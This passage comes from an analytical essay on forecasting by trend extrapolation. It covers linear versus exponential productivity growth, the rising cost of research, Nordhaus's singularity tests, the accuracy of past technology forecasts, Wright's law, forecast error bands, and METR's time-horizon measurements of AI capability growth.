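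He suggested that each year has a 0.5% to 1% chance of a new break, and that the new yearly gain is proportional to the level of TFP at the time. If that ratio stayed the same on average, growth would be exponential on average over many centuries, even though it was linear within each era. The linear growth matters most for a forecast of the next twenty years, but a forecast of the next three hundred depends almost entirely on the breaks, and there have been only three.

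The Roots of Progress' *Is growth linear, not exponential?* accepts the evidence for recent decades but finds random breaks unsatisfying. Growth over the very long run seems to have been faster than exponential, so breaks should become larger or more frequent, and Philippon's model doesn't explain why they would. The article also asks why computers have not produced a break. Chance is enough to explain this, since at Philippon's odds the probability of going ninety years without a break is between 40% and 64%.

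*report likelihood ratios* traced most of the linear model's postwar advantage to falling volatility. It also compared the linear and exponential models on British data going back to the thirteenth century, giving each model three breaks and eleven parameters. The data were 3,742 times as probable under the exponential model as under the linear one. The author did not trust the exact figure, because the fitting program might have missed a better solution, but concluded that the long British record did not support Philippon.

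Jones and colleagues, including Philippon, answered part of this criticism in 2026. They started with a 90% probability that American TFP growth was exponential and updated it according to how well each model had predicted TFP ten years ahead. By 2022 the probability of linear growth was close to 100%. The result held when they let volatility change three times in both models, or let the trend break. They also slowed the updating, because the standard formula assumes that one of the two models is exactly right and so moves the probabilities towards 0 or 100% too quickly.

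Their results for other countries were slightly weaker than Philippon's, since the linear model did worse than the exponential model in one of the 23. The result for China was inconclusive because its growth sped up sharply around 1980. But professional economists' forecasts of American productivity fit the linear model well, which suggests that these economists do not expect TFP to grow exponentially.

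A straight line is now a better default than an exponential for American TFP over ten or twenty years. The evidence for linear growth over longer periods is much weaker, because the analyst has to add breaks after seeing where they occurred. A curve between the two, such as a quadratic, could fit better than either.

### The rising cost of steady growth

Productivity statistics measure the results of research but not the effort that went into it. Bloom and colleagues, who published their final results in 2020, used an identity in which growth equals research productivity times research effort. If growth is steady while effort rises, research productivity must fall by the same factor. In the table, the figures for crops count only research on improving seeds, and the figures for new drugs use the number approved each year.

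| Area | Period | Research effort multiplied by | Research productivity divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor density | 1971–2014 | 18 | 18 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 23 | 52 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 23 | 19 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | 11 | 4 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 6 | 12 |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | 9 | 5 |
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23 | 41 |

In corn and wheat, research effort did not rise enough to offset the fall in research productivity, so yields grew more slowly at the end of the period than at the beginning. Drug research was at its least productive around 2007 and then partly recovered. For cancer, the years of life gained per clinical trial rose until the mid-1980s and then fell steeply.

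A simple model shows what this implies for future growth. Suppose that

growth rate of A = c × S^λ / A^β

where S is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly further improvements get harder as A rises, and λ allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. With no duplication, λ is 1. Growth can then stay constant only if effort grows β times as fast as productivity. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) reports that American research inputs grew 5.15% a year from 1948 to 2014 while TFP grew 1.41%, a ratio of 3.7. Bloom and colleagues' own estimate of β is about 3.1, which means that each doubling of productivity makes the next percentage gain about 8.6 times as expensive.

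In this model, if research effort stopped growing, progress would slow but not stop. TFP growth that started at 1.4% a year would halve in about 23 years. An exponential trend that has lasted for decades may therefore not continue unless the number of researchers, or of something that can do their work, keeps growing.

### Objections to the research figures

The main objection is that constant percentage growth may be the wrong standard. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions its use as the benchmark for whether ideas are harder to find. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues argue in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that TFP should never be used to measure innovation. Philippon cites their calculation that the number of transistors added per researcher has risen enormously. If transistor density doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014 while research effort rose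 18-fold, that number would have risen more than 100,000-fold.

This objection holds for chips but not for the economy as a whole. Even if American TFP gained the same absolute amount every year while research inputs grew 5.15% a year, the gain per unit of research fell about 28-fold between 1948 and 2014. Philippon agrees that linear growth does not solve the puzzle of declining research productivity.

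Research effort is also hard to measure. Bloom and colleagues mostly divided research spending by the wages of highly educated workers, so a more expensive laboratory counts as more researchers. When they added research on protecting crops from pests and weeds, the fall in research productivity for corn shrank from 52-fold to 12-fold, and research productivity for cotton rose. For the whole economy, Jones and colleagues point out that formal research is only a fraction of innovative activity and that data from before the Second World War are usually missing. If inventors in the 1930s did much of their work outside formal laboratories, total effort has risen by less than 23-fold.

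If researchers partly duplicated one another's work, so that λ were 0.5 instead of 1, the same record would imply that improvements were getting harder only half as fast. Duplication would explain the rest of the apparent increase in difficulty.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) found in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* that American firms now get more patents per unit of research than they used to. Firms whose patents grow faster also tend to have faster productivity growth, and this relationship has been fairly steady for four decades. But the part of productivity growth that patents do not account for has declined. The cause of slower growth may therefore be something other than research, such as how quickly firms adopt one another's ideas. However, patent counts can also rise for legal and strategic reasons, so the finding does not show that ideas are as easy to find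 as before. In either case, research spending has risen while growth has slowed.

### Faster-than-exponential growth over millennia

The record looks completely different over thousands of years. World income per person probably grew by less than 0.1% a year before the Industrial Revolution, compared with about 1.5% between 1870 and 2000. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer explained this acceleration with a loop between people and ideas. More people have more ideas, and better technology feeds more people. If technology grows at a rate proportional to population P, and population rises in step with technology, then

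dP/dt = kP²

where k is a constant. Doubling the population doubles its growth rate, so the curve is a hyperbola.

Kremer found that population growth rose with population for most of history. He also compared regions that rising seas cut off from one another after the last ice age. By about 1500, these regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area, with Eurasia and Africa first, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. This comparison does not depend on ancient population estimates, but it covers only a handful of regions, which differed in many ways besides size.

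In a 2000 paper, the economist Robin Hanson described the growth of world output as a series of three exponential modes (hunting, farming and industry), each about a hundred or more times as fast as the last. He thought this weakly suggested that a fourth mode, with output doubling in days, might arrive within a century. In 2020 David Roodman, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, fitted a hyperbolic model with random shocks to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. The model's median date for infinite output was 2047. Roodman did not expect output to become infinite, and took the result as a sign that growth could be unstable.

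### Why the last two centuries fit poorly

A simple hyperbola that goes to infinity in 2047 implies annual growth of 1.4% in 1973 and 4.8% in 2026. World output grew about 5% a year between 1950 and 1973 and about 3% a year over the following quarter-century. Growth was therefore faster than the curve implies at first, then slowed while the implied rate rose.

The loop broke mainly because people had fewer children as they became richer. World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the late 1960s and is now below 1%. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to population estimates for the previous two thousand years. The curve reached infinity on November 13, 2026, when the actual population was a little over eight billion.

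The other half of the loop, from researchers to productivity growth, also weakened. If growth were proportional to the number of people looking for ideas, the 23-fold increase in American research effort would have made productivity grow 23 times as fast, but growth slowed. If AI systems did the research, higher output could again pay for more researchers and restore the loop, but the added researchers would still have to make up for the falling return to each one.

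The contrast between ancient and modern growth is far too large to be an error, but the ancient data are too poor to show whether growth sped up smoothly or in a few jumps. Published estimates of world population range from 1 million to 10 million for 10,000 BC and from 5 million to 20 million for 5000 BC, so over those five thousand years population could have halved or grown by 0.06% a year. Estimates for AD 1 range from 170 million to 400 million, so growth over the next five thousand years could have been between 0.04% and 0.09% a year. Growth could therefore have sped up or slowed slightly from the first period to the second. Estimates of ancient output are even less reliable, because researchers mostly multiply the population figures by an assumed income per person close to subsistence.

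### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

William Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) asks whether falling computing costs could make the whole economy grow at an ever-increasing rate. It looks for signs of acceleration in recent data instead of extending an ancient trend. Rapid progress in computing is not enough, because its effect on total growth depends on computing's share of the economy. If computing is 5% of the economy and grows 20% a year while everything else grows 1%, total growth is just under 2%. Total growth can approach 20% only if computing grows to be most of the economy.

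Rapid progress in information technology could raise total growth through spending or through production. If people spend a larger share of their income on information goods as they get cheaper, the fast-growing sector gets larger. If prices fall faster than the quantity sold rises, the sector's share shrinks and slower sectors determine total growth. Nordhaus found little sign that spending was shifting toward the industries with the fastest-falling prices.

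On the production side, a singularity depends on how easily capital can replace labor. If replacement is easy enough, cheap computers take over more and more work, capital's share of income rises toward 100%, and the number of human workers stops limiting output. Productivity growth should then accelerate, and capital should grow faster and faster relative to output. Neither had happened when Nordhaus wrote. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of total capital had both risen, but so slowly that he put any singularity about a century or more away.

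Nordhaus's tests are more useful than the projected date. The data predate the spread of generative AI, and the projection extends two slow trends for a hundred years, so a structural break would invalidate it. But anyone can repeat the tests as new figures arrive. If AI were about to cause explosive growth by replacing labor, capital's share of income and the growth of output per hour should both rise much faster than they did in his data.

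## How forecasts from past growth rates turned out

Many forecasters of the 1960s chose the year 2000 as their target, so we can now check their methods against events.

### Speed, carbon dioxide and population

The envelope curve for transport speed proved far too high. Toffler's figures run from locomotives at 100 miles an hour in the 1880s to spacecraft at 18,000 in the 1960s. If we date these to 1880 and 1961, speed doubled about every 11 years, and the curve reaches about 220,000 miles an hour in 2000. The fastest anyone had traveled by then was 24,791 miles an hour, on Apollo 10 in 1969.

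A forecaster who left out spacecraft would have done much better for a while. Speed doubled every 29 years between the locomotives and the aircraft of 1938. Extending that rate gives about 1,760 miles an hour for 2000, when Concorde was carrying passengers at about 1,350. But Concorde retired in 2003, and the same rate gives 3,200 miles an hour for 2025, when airliners flew at about 600.

Earlier forecasters had made the opposite mistake. Clauser (1967), in *Conservatives*, observed that engineers who predicted the speed of aircraft or the power of engines were invariably too cautious. The problems they faced looked so hard that they imagined a natural barrier to further progress. Aircraft records up to then support this. According to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), growth in the airspeed record jumped from 16 miles an hour a year to 129 when the Fairey Delta 2,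 a British research jet, set a new record in 1956. But growth was already slowing when Clauser wrote. The record was 2,070 miles an hour in 1965 and 2,193 in 1976, and the 1976 record still stood in 2000. Toffler's timing was no better. Luu, in *futurist predictions*, found that when Toffler's predictions were specific enough to score, he tended to call a trend important and lasting just before it stopped.

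Slower trends were easier to forecast. *Toward the Year 2000*, the 1967 issue of *Daedalus* that contained Schön's essay, records a correct prediction by the oceanographer Roger Revelle that the air in 2000 would contain about 25% more carbon dioxide than in 1900. Revelle put growth at the time at a quarter of a percent a year. At that rate the total rise since 1900 would have been only about 18%, so he had probably allowed for rising fuel use. He was much less sure of the effect on temperature, which he put at between a few tenths of a degree and three or four degrees. In the same issue, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute estimated the world's population in 2000 at 6.4 billion, about 4% too high.

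Arithmetic explains part of the difference. Suppose a forecaster overestimates a growth rate by a tenth and looks 33 years ahead. If the true rate is 2% a year, the forecast will be about 7% too high. At 7% a year, it will be about 25% too high, and at 50% a year, it will be about three times the true value. A forecast of rapid growth therefore needs a much more precise estimate of the growth rate to be equally accurate.

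### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

Kahn and Wiener also listed a hundred innovations they thought would "almost certainly occur" by 2000. Few of the items came with a measured trend, so the list mainly tests informed opinion. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books complained in 1968 that such predictions had only amusement value without the reasoning behind them, but found the population and output projections interesting.

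In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts score the list on a five-point scale. About 45% of the items counted as accurate, meaning their average rating was at least as good as "a good prediction of innovation that has materialized". The best-rated items included cheap worldwide communication, business computers and satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation, nuclear explosives for mining and cheap defenses against ballistic missiles.

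Kahn and Wiener had expected to do far better. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, they said they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates. Their book also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, which they treated as even bets, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range, five to one, is a probability of 83%, so they must have thought the main hundred were likelier than that. Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident, but adds that nobody polled other experts at the time, so we can't tell whether 45% was good for its day. Many items were also vague, such as "new techniques in adult education", which were almost certain to appear in some form.

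About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication came true, compared with 50% or less in each of the other eight fields, which included health, materials, defense and aerospace. Albright asked whether Moore's law had made computing more predictable. That seems plausible, because many of the computing forecasts only required existing devices to keep getting cheaper and smaller, as they were already doing at a steady rate, while hibernation required a discovery that nobody knew how to make.

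Other forecasts failed because people didn't want the product. In *the future is not what it used to be*, Kay (1998) notes that automated grocery stores were technically feasible but unpopular. Kay also lists effective weight control as a failure, but drugs that cause large weight loss came into wide use in the 2020s, so that forecast was only early. A panel scoring the list today would probably rate it higher, but a planner who had relied on the forecast date would still have been wrong.

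Technological forecasts typically seem to come true less than half the time. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, also found a success rate below half for Americans' predictions from that period, and experts did little better than anyone else. Predictions of a technology's effects were less accurate than predictions of the technology itself. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* found that predictions in the magazine *MIT Technology Review* had a poor record too, and suggests that forecasters would do better to watch which technologies are improving quickly.

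### Moore's law and Wright's law

The best tests of that advice use costs, because researchers can compare them across many technologies. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected 10 to 39 years of cost and production records for each of 62 technologies, from beer to transistors. They tested six formulas by forecasting costs from each past date.

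The two most successful formulas were

Moore's law: cost = B × e^(−mt)

Wright's law: cost = C × x^(−w)

where t is time, x is the total number of units produced so far, and the other letters are constants. Under Moore's law in this general form, cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, it falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The second formula is named after Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer who published it in 1936. As Basnet and Magee point out, Wright studied only improvements in manufacturing a fixed design, whereas later researchers have applied the formula to whole industries whose designs keep changing.

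Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was close behind. A formula based on annual production alone, which attributes falling costs to economies of scale, did worse over short periods. Nordhaus's formula, which combines time with cumulative production, fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between the remaining formulas. Beer, sodium, sugar and aluminum were among the easiest to forecast.

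Moore's and Wright's laws give similar forecasts because production usually grows exponentially too. The technology theorist Devendra Sahal had already worked out the consequence. If cumulative production is x = A × e^(gt), then t = ln(x/A)/g. Putting this into Moore's law gives

cost = B × (x/A)^(−m/g)

which is Wright's law with w = m/g. Suppose cost falls at a logarithmic rate of 10% a year and production grows at 30%. Then w is one-third, and each doubling of production, which takes 2.3 years, cuts cost by about 21%. Both laws describe this record perfectly. Nagy and colleagues found that the measured values of w were very close to m/g across their 62 technologies.

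We could tell the two laws apart only in an industry where production stopped growing exponentially. If the factories in this example kept annual output constant for ten years, cumulative production would rise fourfold. Cost would fall to 63% of its starting level under Wright's law and to 37% under Moore's law. Such cases were rare in the data, which seldom included large falls in annual production. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) later found that when one law overestimated or underestimated progress, the other usually did so by a similar amount.

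If Wright's law is causal, a government can make a technology cheaper by subsidizing purchases, because manufacturers learn from each unit they make. If cost depends only on time, the subsidy buys equipment early at a high price and does nothing for later buyers. A good fit to Wright's law doesn't show that it is causal, because falling costs also increase sales.

### How quickly forecast errors grow

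Farmer and Lafond's random walk makes it possible to estimate how wrong an extrapolation is likely to be. In symbols, it is yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ, where y is the logarithm of cost, μ is the drift and n is the year's shock. The forecaster doesn't know μ and estimates it as the average yearly change over the past m years. A forecast τ years ahead is the current value plus τ times this estimate. It can go wrong in two ways. The future shocks add up, contributing σ²τ to the variance of the error, where σ is the standard deviation of one year's shock. The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, with variance σ²/m, and the forecast multiplies that mistake by τ. Together these give

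error variance = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

Over short periods, the shocks contribute most to the forecast error. Uncertainty about the drift contributes equally when the forecast period is as long as the data record, and contributes more over longer periods.

The table applies the formula to a technology with σ = 0.15, 20 years of data and an estimated drift of −0.10, which is close to the historical record for solar panels. Each factor gives a 95% band, so a factor of 2 means the band runs from half to twice the central forecast. The last column allows for the tendency of good and bad years to come in runs.

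| Years ahead | Central forecast, % of today's cost | Band factor, simplest version | Band factor, allowing for runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 61 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 37 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| 20 | 14 | 6.4 | 12 |

In the simplest version, the cost after 20 years could be anywhere from 2% to 87% of today's. After ten years of expected decline, the range still includes costs higher than today's.

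Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with more than 6,000 forecasts of up to 20 years, each using only six years of data. Errors were larger for longer forecasts, much as the formula predicted, but the average squared error was about twice what its simplest version implied. Allowing for runs of good and bad years removed most of the discrepancy. Costs fell slightly more slowly than forecast over the longest periods, but forecasts of up to 11 years had no significant bias. Using more years of data reduced the errors.

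Technologies that improved faster were also more erratic, with the noise σ rising roughly as 0.02 + 0.76 × the rate of improvement. At a logarithmic rate of 50% a year, σ would be about 0.4. With 20 years of data, the five-year band in the simplest version would then widen from a factor of 2 to a factor of 7.

These tests probably make extrapolation look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly over the full record, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. A forecaster at the start of those records could not have known which ones to leave out. About three-quarters of the remaining technologies were chemicals, many of them with fewer than 20 years of data, so the sample is weak evidence of how long exponential trends last in other industries.

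Their forecast for solar panels has held up fairly well so far. Starting from 82 cents a watt in 2013, it gives a central estimate of 27 cents for 2024, in 2013 dollars, with a 95% band from 6 cents to $1.24. By the end of 2024, Chinese manufacturers were selling panels for roughly 10 cents a watt, or about 7 cents in 2013 dollars. That was inside the band, but only about a quarter of the central estimate. A glut of panels had pushed the price down, so some of the fall may be temporary.

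Farmer and Lafond also extrapolated solar output, with much less success. The trend suggested that solar could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027, but in 2024 it supplied about 7% of electricity and a much smaller share of all energy. They had warned that production was more likely than cost to depart from exponential growth, and they gave this projection no error band. They offered it as a contrast to an International Energy Agency scenario in which solar panels supplied 16% of electricity in 2050. Solar now looks likely to reach that level much sooner.

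### Why early data cannot locate a ceiling

An extrapolation of output should eventually allow for a ceiling, but forecasters can't tell where it is until growth slows, and they detect the slowdown later when the data are noisy. For example, a technology might follow a logistic curve, with a growth rate that starts at 0.30 and falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling reached, and with yearly shocks of 0.15. A forecaster who compares average growth in two separate decades can be reasonably confident of a slowdown only if the averages differ by about 0.13. If the technology was far below its ceiling in the first decade, it would have to average about 45% of the ceiling in the second, when nearly half its growth would be over.

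Fitted S-curves tend to put the ceiling too low. Wagenvoort found that this bias can persist even when the data cover 30% of the curve, and that the estimates also vary widely. The same fits estimate the growth rate and the noise with little bias, so Wagenvoort uses those estimates to correct the ceiling. He simulates many technologies with a known ceiling, fits S-curves to them, and measures how far the fitted ceilings fall short. If simulations with a ceiling of 100 typically give a fitted value of 60, an estimate of 30 from real data should be raised to 50. For electric cars and solar power, the correction pointed to continued growth.

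Forecasts are still uncertain after the bias is corrected, and some technologies may not exceed expectations. Wagenvoort's separate forecasting method puts solar output in 2050 above nearly all the scenarios used by the UN's climate panel, but its central forecast for wind, about 5 petawatt-hours a year, is below many of them.

Forecasters can also misread a curve that fits well. Tankwa (2026), in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, warns against treating total stock, annual additions and market share as interchangeable. Suppose the number of solar panels in use follows a logistic curve and no panels wear out. Annual installations peak when the stock reaches half its ceiling, so a plot of installations will show a decline from then on, even though the number of panels has yet to double. The stock's percentage growth rate falls from the start, so an analyst could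 correctly describe the early years as a slowdown, or as a speed-up because annual installations are rising.

Tankwa considers curve fits especially prone to overconfidence when a technology is at an early stage, and treats S-curves as patterns that often occur but don't determine how a technology will grow. A technology can stall because a government withdraws support or a rival improves. The stall would look like an early ceiling in the data, even though growth might resume later.

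### Jumps off the trend

Extrapolation can also fail because progress suddenly leaps ahead. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for such cases to judge how likely a leap in AI might be. It measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if a record had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, which is a jump of 95 years.

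Of the 38 trends it examined, 20 had at least one jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Twelve had a jump of more than a century that was clearly off the earlier trend. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was equal to about 2,000 years of earlier progress in message speed, and nuclear weapons were equal to about 7,000 years of earlier progress in energy released per pound of explosive. Particle accelerators, chess programs and telecommunications capacity showed no jump of even ten years.

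AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the rate for technology in general should be lower than 12 out of 38. Many of the jumps are also doubtful. Grace (2020) counts ten events that clearly produced more than a century of progress and five that clearly produced between ten and a hundred years. Another 48 events departed from the earlier trend less certainly, often because that trend was unclear. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship size had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if it had been growing hyperbolically.

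A jump does not show whether progress will then speed up or slow down. The maximum temperature at which materials superconduct rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a jump in the 1980s and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. The early Egyptian pyramids were also far above the previous trend in building height, but nobody built anything taller than the tallest pyramid for nearly four thousand years, according to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history*.

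Jumps this large are hard to reconcile with Farmer and Lafond's error bands. At 3% a year, a century of progress is a 19-fold improvement, while the one-year band in the table is a factor of 1.4. Farmer and Lafond also found little sign of extreme shocks in their cost data. The two studies probably differ because AI Impacts mostly tracked the best performance anyone had achieved, which a single machine can suddenly raise. The average cost of a product changes more gradually, as manufacturers adopt the new method and learn to use it. Nuclear weapons fit this explanation. They were thousands of years ahead of the trend in energy per pound, but AI Impacts found no clear evidence that they made explosive energy cheaper.

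## Measured trends in AI capability

Most records of AI progress cover less than fifteen years, and the most quoted one starts in 2019. Some track what developers put into AI systems, mainly computing power and money, while the others track what the systems can do, which is harder to measure.

### Computing, spending and efficiency

Developers train AI models by running an enormous amount of arithmetic, called compute, over text and other data. According to estimates published in 2024, the compute used to train the leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, doubling every five or six months. The world's total capacity for AI computing has grown a little more slowly, about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

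Better chips explain only part of this growth. AI chip performance per dollar has risen by about 49% a year, while the cost of the largest training runs rose about 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to 2024. Together these would multiply compute by about 3.6 each year, with spending contributing about two-thirds of the increase on a logarithmic scale. Longer training runs probably explain some of the growth beyond that. Spending can't keep growing this fast for long. At 2.4-fold a year, a developer that paid $100 million for a training run in 2023 would pay $46 billion in 2030 and more than $600 billion in 2033.

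Researchers also find ways to get the same result from less compute. The compute needed for language models to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a similar baseline of about 2.5-fold annual growth in efficiency at a fixed task, but allows anything from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. The range is wide partly because developers usually change their methods and the size of their models at the same time, and often keep both secret.

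### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score automatically. It pays skilled people to do them as quickly as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that times of one hour and four hours average to two. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that these times are probably longer than a professional would need for familiar work, because the contractors start with little context. A two-hour task is therefore closer to what a new employee could do in two hours than to what an experienced one could.

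METR then runs an AI system on each task six times, checks the runs for cheating, and fits a logistic curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the probability of success, t is the time people need, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. If h is two hours and β is 1, the system should succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks, 67% of one-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

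A β of about 1 is realistic. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that the 80% horizon lags the 50% horizon by about two doublings, which makes it a quarter as long. Both horizons doubled at almost the same pace, every 213 and 212 days. By the same formula, a system with a 50% horizon of two hours would have a 99% horizon of just over a minute. METR doesn't report the 99% horizon, because measuring it would take many more tasks, all very short.

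The 50% success rate is an average over tasks that vary widely. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of about that length, it succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. AI agents also usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so the horizon does not measure how long a system works.

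The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of the leading models' horizons against their release dates. The line's slope gives the doubling time.

### The doubling time and its revisions

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced this method and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It also suggested that growth may have sped up in 2024. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) repeated the calculation with more tasks. METR updated the plot again in November 2026, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the new doubling time as 3.6 months, citing The Information.

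| Models covered | Doubling time | Yearly growth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold | Kwa and colleagues |
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | METR |
| 2023–2025 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | METR |
| 2024–2025 | 89 days | 17-fold | METR |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10-fold | Faisal |

The choice of tasks affects these figures considerably. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, although the models hadn't changed. METR acknowledged that it had no rigid rule for selecting tasks and that the new ones probably differed slightly in difficulty.

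Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. Counting people's failed attempts, however, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon doubles, and the line on a logarithmic plot moves up without getting steeper. The slope would change only if the error grew with task length, for example because METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people. ErnestScribbler could not test for this.

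Later models allow a rough check of the competing rates. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025. After 290 days, a doubling time of 196 days would raise that to about 15 hours, 131 days to 25 hours, and 89 days to 51 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra appeared at about that time, and Faisal reports that it can finish tasks of about a work week, or 40 hours. That favors the faster rates, but not conclusively, because the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 extended to 12 hours, from which even the slowest rate would have reached 34 hours. METR had also changed the tasks in the meantime.

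Some of the earlier growth may have been easier to achieve, because Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks barely get harder for AI as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. The horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling about every 174 days, and most of that rise was within this easier range. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-6 Astra, it doubled about every 106 days with no such range to cross. Growth has therefore probably sped up, and the plot may understate the speedup.

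### When models outgrow the tasks

A model's horizon is hard to estimate when the model can do nearly every task in the test. Suppose the hardest part of the test is 31 tasks of eight hours each. With β at 1, a model with a 40-hour horizon should solve about 26 of them, and a model with an 80-hour horizon about 28. Luck could easily produce a difference of two tasks. A model that solved every task in the test would have no finite horizon estimate, because the fit would keep improving as h increased.

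This had become a practical problem by early 2026. METR's enlarged set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but people had been timed on only five of them, and METR relied on estimates for the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Small decisions in the analysis also began to matter more. METR (2026) describes a mistake in regularization, a penalty that keeps a fit from producing extreme values. Correcting the mistake cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones.

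In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A month later, it tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. METR (2026) could not set an upper limit on what the model could do, and judged it roughly on trend, based partly on information from Anthropic.

The update that followed in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), models had to design new AI evaluations for one task, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Longer tasks can extend the range of the plot, but they can't show whether progress on automatically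 scored work carries over to work that calls for judgment.

### Time horizons in ordinary work

AI companies have begun to measure horizons on their own work, and the results are far lower. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares figures from OpenAI and Google with 80% horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores. For the same models, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of September 2026, Naam extrapolated a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies that OpenAI's was about 12 minutes.

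The gap is probably smaller than that. If the best 50% horizon in September was about 40 hours, the 80% horizon should have been nearer to 10 hours than to 27, or about 50 times OpenAI's figure. Impossible tasks could explain some of the remaining gap, an objection Naam also considers. If 15% of requests at a company are impossible or too vague for anyone to complete, a model has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With β at 1, that cuts the 80% horizon to a quarter of its length. If 20% are impossible, there is no 80% horizon, because no task is short enough.

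Even so, these corrections would have to be very large to close the gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. METR likewise found that models perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when it is scored automatically. The time horizon is best read as a measure of well-specified, checkable work, mostly in software.

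### Why percentage scores level off

Most AI tests report the percentage of questions or tasks that a system gets right. A percentage can't exceed 100, so it can't grow exponentially for long, however fast the system improves. Ge and colleagues note that METR invented the time horizon because of this limitation.

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). The top score thus doubled about four times in roughly a year, but it can double only once more because it cannot exceed 100%.

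A forecaster could instead use the odds of success, which have no upper limit. They rose 27-fold in the first year, from about 1:39 to 1:1.4. If they rose by the same factor in each of the next two years, the score would reach about 95% and then 99.8%. Measured in percentage points, progress would appear to speed up and then nearly stop, with yearly gains of 39, 54 and 5 points, even though the odds grew at a constant rate.

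The result also depends heavily on one model, Fable 5.2. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both score about 21% in Anthropic's table, so without Fable 5.2 the rise would have been about half as large. Two dates and one leading score are not enough to establish any growth curve.

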